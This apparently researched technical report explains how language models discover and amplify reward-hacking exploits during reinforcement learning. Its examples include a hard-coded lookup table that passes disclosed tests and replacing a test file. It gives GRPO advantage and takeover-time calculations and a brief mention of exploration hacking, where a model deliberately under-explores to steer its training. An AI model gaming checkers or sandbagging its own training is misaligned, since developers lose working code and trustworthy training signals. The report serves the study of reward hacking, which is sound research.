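# How language models discover exploits during reinforcement learning

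## What it means to discover an exploit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it as a late stage of training. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then usually learns from worked examples of good answers. After that, reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to the scores of answers it has written itself.

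Reward functions often have flaws, and systems trained on them often exploit those flaws. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, defines reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Discovery is necessary because training can only raise the probability of something the system has already done at least once. A flaw in the reward function therefore does no harm if the language model never writes an answer that exploits it.

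### One training step

In an invented programming task, the prompt asks for a function that takes a list of parcel weights and a van's capacity and returns the smallest number of vans that can carry all the parcels. It gives three examples, all with a capacity of 10. Parcels of 4, 4 and 2 need one van, parcels of 6, 6 and 5 need three, and parcels of 7, 5, 5 and 3 need two. An automatic checker runs the submitted function on only these three inputs. The reward is 1 if all three results are right and 0 otherwise.

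Training against such a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for the later stages of training. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a checking function that gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise, on mathematics problems and on instructions where a program can test compliance. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used the same kind of reward for mathematics, logic and code. For code, the checker ran each program against predefined test cases.

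*DeepSeek-R1* used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek's researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The language model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. It writes an answer one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A complete answer is called a rollout. Each GRPO step begins by sampling several rollouts per prompt, and the number per prompt is the group size. *DeepSeekMath* used a group size of 64. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, with 32 questions per step, which makes 512 rollouts per step and about 5.3 million over the 10,400 steps used to train its first model.

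Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software divides the model's raw score for every token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one token is a hundred times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is ten thousand times as likely at 0.5 and only ten times as likely at 2. According to *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), developers either fix the temperature for a run or tune it by hand. *DeepSeek-R1* used a temperature of 1 at first and 0.7 in a later stage, where higher values led to incoherent text.

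Suppose sixteen rollouts answer the van task, and each is then scored by running its program against the tests. Twelve programs fail at least one test. Three properly search the possible ways of loading the vans, and pass. The last does no searching and only looks up the answer in a table. It returns one if the weights are 4, 4 and 2, three if they are 6, 6 and 5, and two if they are 7, 5, 5 and 3. This program also passes, so four rollouts receive a reward of 1 and twelve receive 0.

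The algorithm then compares each rollout's reward with the group average of 0.25. The four passing rollouts are 0.75 above the average, and the other twelve are 0.25 below it. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes GRPO's typically large groups to this comparison, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to other answers to the same prompt. Older methods trained a separate network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

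Finally, the update changes the model's weights so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. To keep the change small, a clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update from the van task can also alter its answers to other tasks. The next step draws its rollouts from the updated policy.

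In this update, the lookup table gets the same advantage as the three genuine solutions because the algorithm distinguishes answers only by their reward. If all sixteen rollouts fail, or all sixteen pass, every reward equals the average and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, every advantage is zero. That prompt then provides no signal about which answers to prefer.

### What the checker scores and what the developer wants

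The van task has two rewards, and only the proxy reward is used in training. The proxy reward is what the checker scores, which here is agreement on three inputs. The true reward is what the developer wants, a function that works for any parcels and any van. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for coding tasks. They count a rollout as reward hacking when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, and they don't use the true reward in training. A loophole is a flaw that lets the two rewards differ. In the van task, the loophole is that the checker uses three inputs the prompt has already disclosed, and the lookup table is an exploit of it.

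This definition depends only on results, so it also covers wrong answers that involve no cheating. A seventeenth rollout might take the parcels in order and put each into the first van with room. It would pass all three tests, but if the last four parcels arrived in the order 3, 5, 5, 7, it would use three vans where two would do. Someone reading the code would call this an honest mistake and the lookup table a cheat, but both have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the update strengthens both. An exploit can therefore enter training by accident, when a wrong answer happens to pass the tests.

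A loophole can come from something other than the choice of tests. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward signal from learning environments with too few constraints, where the scoring may be sensible but the agent can get around the task. They add that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. If the van task had given the model write access to the test file, a rollout could have replaced the tests with ones that always pass.

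RLVR is attractive partly because it has no learned reward model to exploit. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one failure mode for RLVR, solutions that pass verification without being correct, and gives weak test cases in code as an example. This failure mode is broad for code because a handful of tests can rarely specify what a program should do on every input.

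*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that, across the set of all policies that choose with some randomness, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, which would make it useless for training. Nearly every imperfect proxy therefore has a loophole, meaning that some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but earns less true reward. The theorem does not establish whether a training run would get near such a policy, which matters a great deal in practice.

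### Reachable, discovered, dominant

An exploit is reachable if the policy samples it often enough for it to appear during the run. Almost any text, including a lookup table, is possible, because the conversion from scores to probabilities gives every token some chance. Whether an exploit is reachable depends on how large its probability is and on the number of rollouts. The initial exploit rate is the share of rollouts that contain the exploit before reinforcement learning begins. If one rollout in ten thousand writes a lookup table, a run of a thousand rollouts will probably never produce one. At that rate, a run as long as the first one in *DeepSeek-R1* would produce about five hundred, provided that all its tasks had the same loophole. The rate also changes during training, since every update shifts the policy, so an exploit that was unreachable at the start can become reachable later.

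Discovery occurs when a rollout first uses the exploit and earns reward for it. Sampling the exploit without earning reward does not count. If the lookup table contains a typo, for example, the program fails, and when other rollouts in the group passed, the update makes such tables slightly less likely. A successful discovery is barely visible in the training logs because it adds only one pass to the hundreds of rollouts in that step and earns the same proxy reward as a genuine solution.

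The exploit takes over when it becomes the policy's usual answer. Researchers date this by its onset, the training step at which exploits become common. Each study picks its own threshold, often half of all rollouts. Discovery does not guarantee onset. One small update may leave the lookup table nearly as rare as before, and many groups may pass before another one appears. Genuine solutions also compete with it, because they earn the same reward. Hard prompts favor the exploit. If fifteen genuine attempts fail and one table passes, only the table scores above the group average, by about 0.94 compared with 0.75 in the easier group. A table of expected outputs is also as easy to write for a hard problem as for a simple one, as long as the prompt discloses the tests.

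Distinguishing these stages matters for interpreting experiments. If a run ends without exploits, the model may never have sampled one, may have sampled only broken ones, or may have been rewarded for a working one too rarely for it to spread. If exploits become common at step 500, the model may have discovered them at step 1 or at step 450. Changing the checker, the number of rollouts or the starting model can affect one stage without affecting the others.

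### Where new behaviour comes from

The classic cases of reward hacking come from games. Dharna and colleagues retell the best known, from 2016, in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the in-game score as its reward. The researchers assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average the agent scored 20 percent more than human players.

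In a later case, published in 2020, agents could reach an exploit only because of what they had learned earlier. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and the seekers learned to climb over walls with the ramps. After further rounds, seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump on top of the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents apply force to themselves whether or not they stood on the ground. The simulator had this flaw from the start, but an agent moving at random would almost never bring a box to a ramp, climb onto the box and steer it.

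Agents of this kind typically start with no knowledge of their task and have to learn everything from random moves. A language model starts reinforcement learning with a prior, the habits and knowledge left by pretraining. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) stresses how much more this prior contains than the starting policies of classic game and robot experiments. Much of the prior is useful skill, but some of it is shortcuts. Public code is full of functions that return a constant to satisfy a test, disabled tests, and error handlers that hide failures. A language model that writes a lookup table is using something familiar at the wrong moment, whereas the boat's circling of the lagoon was new behaviour.

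The prior also limits which exploits training can discover. Tuyls and colleagues note that GRPO and similar algorithms make no progress if the starting model almost never samples a rewarded answer. They are discussing correct answers, but the argument also applies to exploits, because the algorithms treat all rewarded rollouts alike.

Language models also differ from game-playing agents in where variation comes from. In a game, chance events and opponents can put the agent in situations it did not choose. When a language model writes an answer, each new state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the model's own token probabilities (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). Models that run commands and read the output do receive some surprises from outside, but sampling still decides which commands they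 run. Researchers have begun to adapt the novelty bonuses and search methods of classic reinforcement learning to language models, but in common practice exploration still comes mainly from random token choice. Exploration hacking, the subject of a paper of the same name, is different because the model deliberately explores too little to influence the outcome of its own training.

Random token choice produces shallow variety. Yang and colleagues observe that a model can generate many versions of a solution that all follow the same high-level strategy. Sixteen answers to the van task may differ in their variable names and comments but use the same algorithm. A higher temperature makes each token choice more random, but it does not steer the model towards a different plan.

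Shortcuts may have an advantage under these conditions. According to the same survey, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, since each step depends on the ones before it and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. A proper search over van loadings requires many correct choices in a row, while the lookup table takes only a few lines. Most of the table's improbability probably comes from the first line, where the program compares the input with a known test case, because the rest is easy to predict after that.

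## The mathematics of discovering and amplifying a rare exploit

An exploit may be rare mostly because the model is unlikely to write its first line, but only the exploit's total probability matters for discovery. After discovery, how fast the exploit becomes more common depends on how the algorithm turns a reward into an update.

### The chance of sampling an exploit

Let p be the probability that one rollout contains a working exploit. A rollout misses the exploit with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent draws from the same policy, N of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one exploit is

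1 − (1 − p)^N.

One experiment on LeetCode programming problems started from p = 0.09 percent, or about one exploit in 1,100 rollouts. At that rate, a step of 256 rollouts contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.9991^256, or about 21 percent. The first exploit therefore appears after an average of 1/0.21, or about 5, steps. The chance that at least one has appeared is about 50 percent after three steps and 90 percent after ten. A developer who read 256 answers from the starting model would have a 79 percent chance of seeing no exploits.

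If p is the same for every prompt, the chance of an exploit in a step depends on the total number of rollouts, not on how they are grouped. Sixteen prompts with 16 rollouts each and four prompts with 64 each both give 21 percent. If p varies between prompts, the grouping matters. Suppose the policy uses the exploit in 9 percent of rollouts on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, which keeps the average at 0.09 percent. A step with 256 different prompts and one rollout each still has a 21 percent chance of an exploit, but the chance falls to 12 percent with 16 prompts of 16 rollouts and to 4 percent with four prompts of 64. The expected number of exploits per step is 0.23 in every case, but larger groups concentrate them in fewer steps.

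Researchers use the same formula, under the name pass@k, for the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) graded mathematics problems by how many samples a model needed before its first correct answer. It labelled a problem "Beyond" if 256 samples contained no correct answer. By that test, an exploit with p = 0.09 percent would usually count as "Beyond" too.

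The label means something different for an exploit. A genuine solution usually has to be found on its own problem, so if a run visits a problem twice with groups of 16 rollouts, the model has only 32 chances to solve it. A lookup table works on every prompt that discloses its tests, so every rollout on every such prompt is another chance to discover this exploit.

### The advantage of a rewarded exploit

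Suppose the checker rewards k of the G rollouts in a group, and let q = k/G be the rewarded fraction. The average reward is then q and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(q(1 − q)), so GRPO gives every rewarded rollout the advantage

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q),

and every failed rollout gets −√(q/(1 − q)). In the van task, four of sixteen rollouts passed, so each passing program had an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one had −0.58.

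If an exploit is the only rewarded rollout in a group of G, q is 1/G and its advantage is √(G − 1), the highest a rewarded rollout can get in a group of that size. This is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call a group of rollouts silent if all of them fail or all succeed, because the group then adds nothing to the update. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability s, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. They applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, 44 percent of prompts would be silent with groups of 8, and 17 percent with groups of 64. The model failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4.0 percent of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2 percent.

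A first exploit has the greatest effect in a group that would otherwise be silent because every other attempt failed. There it receives the full advantage of √(G − 1). In a group where every other attempt succeeded, an exploit receives zero advantage because the genuine solutions earn the same reward.

The proportion of all-failure groups changes during training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked it in *Knapsack RL* for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with eight rollouts per prompt. The share of prompts whose rollouts all failed peaked near 95 percent early in the run. Late in the run it was still around 20 percent, while the share whose rollouts all succeeded had risen to 40 percent.

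### How group size affects the push

GRPO averages over the rollouts in a group, so a larger advantage does not necessarily mean a larger update. In a group of G rollouts, a lone exploit's weight in that average is √(G − 1)/G, which is 0.24 when G is 16 and 0.12 when G is 64. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, when rewards are one or zero, the update from a prompt is a direction multiplied by a size. The direction points from the average failed rollout towards the average rewarded one. The size is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of rewarded rollouts. This equals the weight above when k = 1.

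Larger groups are also more likely to contain the exploit. When Gp is much less than one, the chance that a group contains exactly one exploit is about Gp. Multiplying by the weight gives the expected push on the exploit from one prompt:

Gp × √(G − 1)/G = p√(G − 1).

The push is 3.9p for a group of 16 and 7.9p for a group of 64, so quadrupling the group size roughly doubles it. This also holds when the total number of rollouts is fixed and larger groups mean fewer prompts, because the algorithm averages over prompts too. The calculation assumes that all other rollouts fail, and it agrees with the leading term of the exact sum that Bay and Yearick derive for a finite group.

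The expected push grows with group size because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks as the group grows if only one sample succeeds. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division. A lone exploit then has an advantage of 1 − 1/G, and the expected push is p(1 − 1/G). This changes little with group size, from 0.94p for a group of 16 to 0.98p for a group of 64. The sizes of the GRPO and Dr. GRPO pushes are not directly comparable, because a developer can offset a constant factor by changing the learning rate.

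Once GRPO's groups are large enough to contain the exploit regularly, making them larger has little effect on the expected push, which approaches a limit of √(p(1 − p)). For a prompt with a 5 percent success rate, a group needs 69 rollouts to reach 95 percent of this limit. For a rate of 0.09 percent, Bay and Yearick's approximate formula gives almost 2,800 rollouts, and they note that it underestimates the number needed at extreme rates. At that rate, groups of 16 and 64 reach only about 12 and 23 percent of the limit, so in real runs the expected push toward a rare exploit is far below the limit.

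*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also argues for more rollouts per prompt, but from a different analysis. It simplifies an answer to a single token and considers one training step. Sampled correct tokens earn a positive reward, sampled wrong tokens earn a negative one, and unsampled tokens earn zero. The update makes the sampled correct tokens more likely and the sampled wrong ones less likely, and both changes add to the total probability of correct answers. Unsampled tokens can become more or less likely. If the sampled rewards are positive on balance, the update lowers the probability of every unsampled token, including the correct ones.

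The expected contribution of a token with probability p to this uncertain part is p²(1 − p)^N. This shrinks as the number of rollouts N grows, so the paper expects larger groups to give more reliable gains. Since the checker rewards a working exploit, the exploit counts as a correct token in this analysis, and it can lose a little probability in a step where the policy samples genuine solutions but misses the exploit. More rollouts give such a rare exploit limited protection. At p = 0.09 percent, going from 16 to 512 rollouts reduces the expected contribution by only about 36 percent.

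The researchers simulated a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Larger groups of samples raised the total probability of correct tokens faster, and very large groups eliminated the drops in the probability of individual correct tokens. The researchers then continued training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps. With 16 rollouts per prompt, its mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 in 134 hours. With 512, it reached 62.85 in 123 hours. The share of samples usable for training was 41 percent with 16 rollouts and 62 percent with 512.

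These gains are small, and they measure test performance rather than exploits. The experiments covered only two group sizes, and the run with 512 rollouts also used fewer prompts per step and a higher learning rate. The training method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, so the √(G − 1) effect does not explain the improvement.

### Why hard prompts favor exploits

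The advantage formula gives the size of an exploit's edge on hard prompts. The table shows what happens to one exploit in a group of 16 as the number of genuine solutions in the group changes.

| Genuine solutions in the group | Exploit's advantage in GRPO | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an exploit gets almost four times as much credit in a group with no genuine solutions as in a group with seven. Without the division, it gets a little under twice as much. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the extra weight a question-level difficulty bias, which applies to very easy questions as well as very hard ones. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, and compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, on the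 quarter of prompts that started out hardest. After 150 steps, the average success rate on those prompts was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. The simulation had no exploits, but the arithmetic is the same for any rewarded answer.

Genuine solutions also compete with exploits for probability, as the following calculation, original to this report, illustrates. Suppose that on one prompt the policy uses the exploit with probability p, solves the task properly with probability s and otherwise fails. Suppose also that each of these three behaviours has its own score, which the update can adjust independently. Plain policy gradient, the basic method without GRPO's division, then raises the exploit's score in proportion to p(1 − p − s) and the genuine solution's score in proportion to s(1 − p − s).

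The two behaviours earn the same advantage each time they appear, so the more common one is reinforced more often and its share of rewarded answers grows. If s is 25 percent and p is 0.09 percent, the exploit starts with 0.36 percent of rewarded answers. On average, training can only lower that share, so even after it has eliminated failures, the exploit will make up no more than about 0.36 percent of answers to this prompt. If s is zero, the same exploit ends up in 100 percent of answers. GRPO leads to the same outcome because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards scales both behaviours' advantages by the same factor.

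Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, an exploit that becomes dominant on hard prompts can spread to prompts the model could have solved. Exploits may also transfer better than genuine solutions, since lookup tables vary less from problem to problem than proper algorithms do. Weaker competition on hard prompts may explain an effect of task order in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026).

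Exploits can gain a further advantage by being short. The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, which Liu, Chen and colleagues point out produces larger updates for shorter correct answers. If a complete answer with a lookup table has 200 tokens and one with a proper search has 2,000, each token of the table receives ten times as much reinforcement. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. The effect depends on the total length of the answer, so a short program at the end of a long chain of reasoning gains little.

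Some methods for avoiding silent groups could help exploits. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward and samples replacements. On a prompt the model never solves properly, this filter keeps only groups that contain an exploit.

Knapsack RL keeps the hard prompts and gives them more rollouts. Li and colleagues calculate that a prompt with success rate s needs 1/s + 1/(1 − s) − 1 rollouts on average to produce a mixed group, meaning one with both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 1 percent, that is about 100 rollouts, and a 90 percent chance of a mixed group requires 229. Their method distributes a fixed total of rollouts among prompts according to expected benefit. The benefit is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by s(1 − s)², which approximates the gain in success rate from one update and is largest when s is one third. The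 method takes s from the previous pass through the data. Prompts with no recorded success get whatever rollouts are left over.

This rule gave each prompt eight rollouts on average, but some prompts received as many as 93. Li and colleagues report that it raised the share of samples that affect the update by 20 to 40 percent and improved average mathematics scores by about two to four points over ordinary GRPO. They tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The theory assumes that rollouts are independent and covers only one update at a time.

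The allocation rule treats exploits and genuine successes alike. The first exploit on a hard prompt would raise its recorded success rate from zero to a small positive value, and the rule would then give the prompt more rollouts, as if the model were starting to learn it. This is an inference from the formula, since Li and colleagues did not study loopholes. Their results do show that an early success can fail to lead to more. After 1,000 steps, 3,596 of the 17,917 training prompts were in the category with no successes, although 577 of them had produced at least one success earlier in the run.

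### From discovery to takeover

The time an exploit takes to spread depends on what the algorithm maximises. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several common algorithms maximise an increasing function of the success probability p, and that the choice of advantage determines the function. REINFORCE, the classic form of policy gradient, maximises p itself. GRPO, which divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, approximately maximises arcsin(√p). Dividing by the variance instead would give a function close to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). All these functions are highest when every answer succeeds, so the choice affects the speed and path of training more than its end point.

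To calculate how long an exploit takes to spread under each of these functions, consider a policy that either uses the exploit and earns 1 or fails and earns 0. A single number, the log-odds of using the exploit, controls this choice on all prompts. Each training step raises the log-odds by the learning rate η times the slope of the function being maximized. The takeover time is the number of steps the exploit needs to go from an initial rate p₀ to half of all rollouts. The slopes come from published work, but the times below are original calculations.

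Under constant growth, the log-odds rise by η at every step, however rare the exploit is. The time to takeover is ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/η, which for small p₀ is about ln(1/p₀)/η, so making a rare exploit ten times rarer delays takeover by about ln(10)/η steps. This law holds only if the algorithm divides by the variance and the groups are large enough that almost every one contains the exploit. Rejection sampling, which keeps drawing answers until it has a set number of successes and trains only on those, gives nearly the same law for rare exploits, but it needs many more rollouts per step because each success takes an average of 1/p draws.

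With plain policy gradient, the log-odds rise by ηp(1 − p), since the policy must sample the exploit before training can reinforce it. Adding up the time spent at each value of p gives

[1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]/η,

or about 1/(ηp₀) for a rare exploit. If the exploit is ten times rarer, it takes about ten times longer to spread. The derivation replaces each random update with its average, and it applies to Dr. GRPO at almost any group size.

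With GRPO's normalised advantage and very large groups, the log-odds rise by η√(p(1 − p)). The time is

2[√((1 − p₀)/p₀) − √(p₀/(1 − p₀))]/η,

or about 2/(η√p₀). An exploit that is a hundred times rarer takes ten times longer. This law assumes that nearly every group contains the exploit.

The table gives the time to takeover in units of 1/η. Only the columns' growth rates can be compared, because each algorithm would use its own learning rate.

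| Initial exploit rate | Constant growth | Normalised advantage, very large groups | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 4.7 | 21 | 120 |
| 0.09% | 7.0 | 67 | 1,124 |
| 0.009% | 9.3 | 211 | 11,129 |

GRPO with ordinary group sizes falls between the last two columns. While the exploit is rare, the push is p√(G − 1), so the takeover time grows as 1/p₀, as in plain policy gradient, but is shorter by a factor of √(G − 1). Once most groups contain the exploit, the square-root law applies. From a starting rate of 0.09 percent, takeover requires about 300 units with groups of 16, about 155 with groups of 64, and 67 in the limit of very large groups.

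The laws also differ in how early the exploit becomes noticeable during training. Under plain policy gradient, an exploit that starts at a rate of 0.09 percent stays below 1 percent for about 90 percent of the time to takeover. Under constant growth, it passes 1 percent about a third of the way through. A developer who checks a hundred sampled answers per step for exploits would have far less time to react under plain policy gradient, relative to the length of the run.

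All three laws leave out parts of real training. The derivations assume that the policy has no genuine solutions that could compete with the exploit. They omit clipping, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the rescaling of updates by optimisers such as Adam. They also do not account for randomness, which matters most at the beginning, when an exploit appears in one step out of five and a single lucky or unlucky sequence can shift the whole curve.

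Deng and colleagues also represent training as shifts in log-odds, but they fit the size of the shifts to real runs and let a reward on one prompt alter behaviour on others. The simple laws do make one testable prediction, about how the time to takeover depends on the starting rate. In the keyword experiments of Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), this dependence was logarithmic for starting rates above about 1 percent, as constant growth predicts.

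## Tests of whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour or sharpens old

The takeover times above apply only if the policy already uses the exploit at some rate above zero. Some researchers suspect that nearly every behaviour reinforcement learning makes common in a language model also occurred at some rate before training. According to this sharpening hypothesis, training raises the probability of answers the model could already write and adds no new ones. Critics reply that training can also lead a model to solutions it would never have written before. If the sharpening hypothesis is correct, a developer could in principle find every exploit a run might adopt by drawing enough answers from the starting model. However, nearly all the evidence concerns correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

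### Reading a pass@k curve

The main instrument in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers average it over a benchmark for many values of k and plot the result as a curve. They usually draw n answers per problem once, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible selections of k answers that include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

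where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it approaches the share of problems the model can solve at all within a practical number of attempts.

Reinforcement learning can leave a model solving more problems than the base model (the model before this training) when both get few attempts, but fewer when both get many. Suppose the base model solves each of 100 problems in 5 percent of attempts. After training, it solves 80 of them in 60 percent of attempts and the other 20 never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48 on average and the base model 5. The base model overtakes the trained model at 32 attempts, and at 256 it solves practically all 100 while the trained model still solves only 80. When a base model overtakes its trained version with many attempts, training has made some solutions more frequent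 and others so rare that hundreds of attempts no longer produce them.

### The base model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for mathematics, code and questions about images. Most of the trained models came from other teams. The mathematics models included Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, all trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The main code model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 12,000 programming problems. The researchers sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest, such as AIME24, a set of 30 competition questions.

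The trained models were ahead at small k in all three areas, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two trained models known for high AIME24 scores started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind as k grew.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, with eight rollouts per prompt, and tested it at intervals. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

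| Training step | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts slowly fell. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 slightly improved scores when many attempts were allowed, but the base model still eventually scored higher. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's closed only part of the gap.

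Yue and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they claim that base models consistently beat trained ones when given many attempts. They compared six training algorithms using pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model's 96.2 percent. The model trained with Reinforce++ also led on the other two problem sets, by about half a point. Their data better support the finding that training changed pass@256 by a few points at most, while it changed one-attempt accuracy by 14 to 41 points.

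### Were the trained model's solutions already there?

Models with equal pass rates could solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which (number 430) the base model also solved.

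A mathematics checker compares only the final answer, so a model given hundreds of attempts can be right by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain the base model's correct answers, at least on this benchmark.

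The most direct check used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For an answer of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token)),

where P is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean more surprise. The researchers took two AIME24 problems, drew 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one, and scored all of them with the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own answers, so the base model found them unsurprising.

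Results from two problems are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that every reasoning path of the trained model already existed in the base model. Perplexity also averages over the whole answer. If a 1,000-token answer contains one token with a probability of one in ten thousand, and the rest is easy to predict, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1 percent. An exploit that depends on one very unlikely opening line could therefore have ordinary perplexity.

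Tuyls and colleagues ran a similar check on a different 7-billion-parameter model, with one answer per question across a benchmark's test set. The base model assigned higher probability to the GRPO-trained model's answers than to its own, as expected if training sharpens existing behaviour. GRPO also lowered pass rates at large k. The researchers then added a reward bonus for answers whose internal representations differed from those of others in the batch. With the bonus, pass rates at large k matched or exceeded the base model's, and the answers became less probable under the base model. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. The narrower range of answers may therefore come from the usual training recipe rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Since the bonus depends only on how unusual an answer is, an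 unusual exploit would presumably receive it too.

### Problems that training fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. They found 29 problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each of these problems, it solved all 29.

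| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

None of these solutions was rare. A single attempt succeeded 23.5 percent of the time, about 260 times the LeetCode exploit's starting rate of 0.09 percent. The result supports the view that reinforcement learning sharpens old behaviour on problems a model can already nearly solve, but it provides little evidence about behaviour that appears once in a thousand rollouts.

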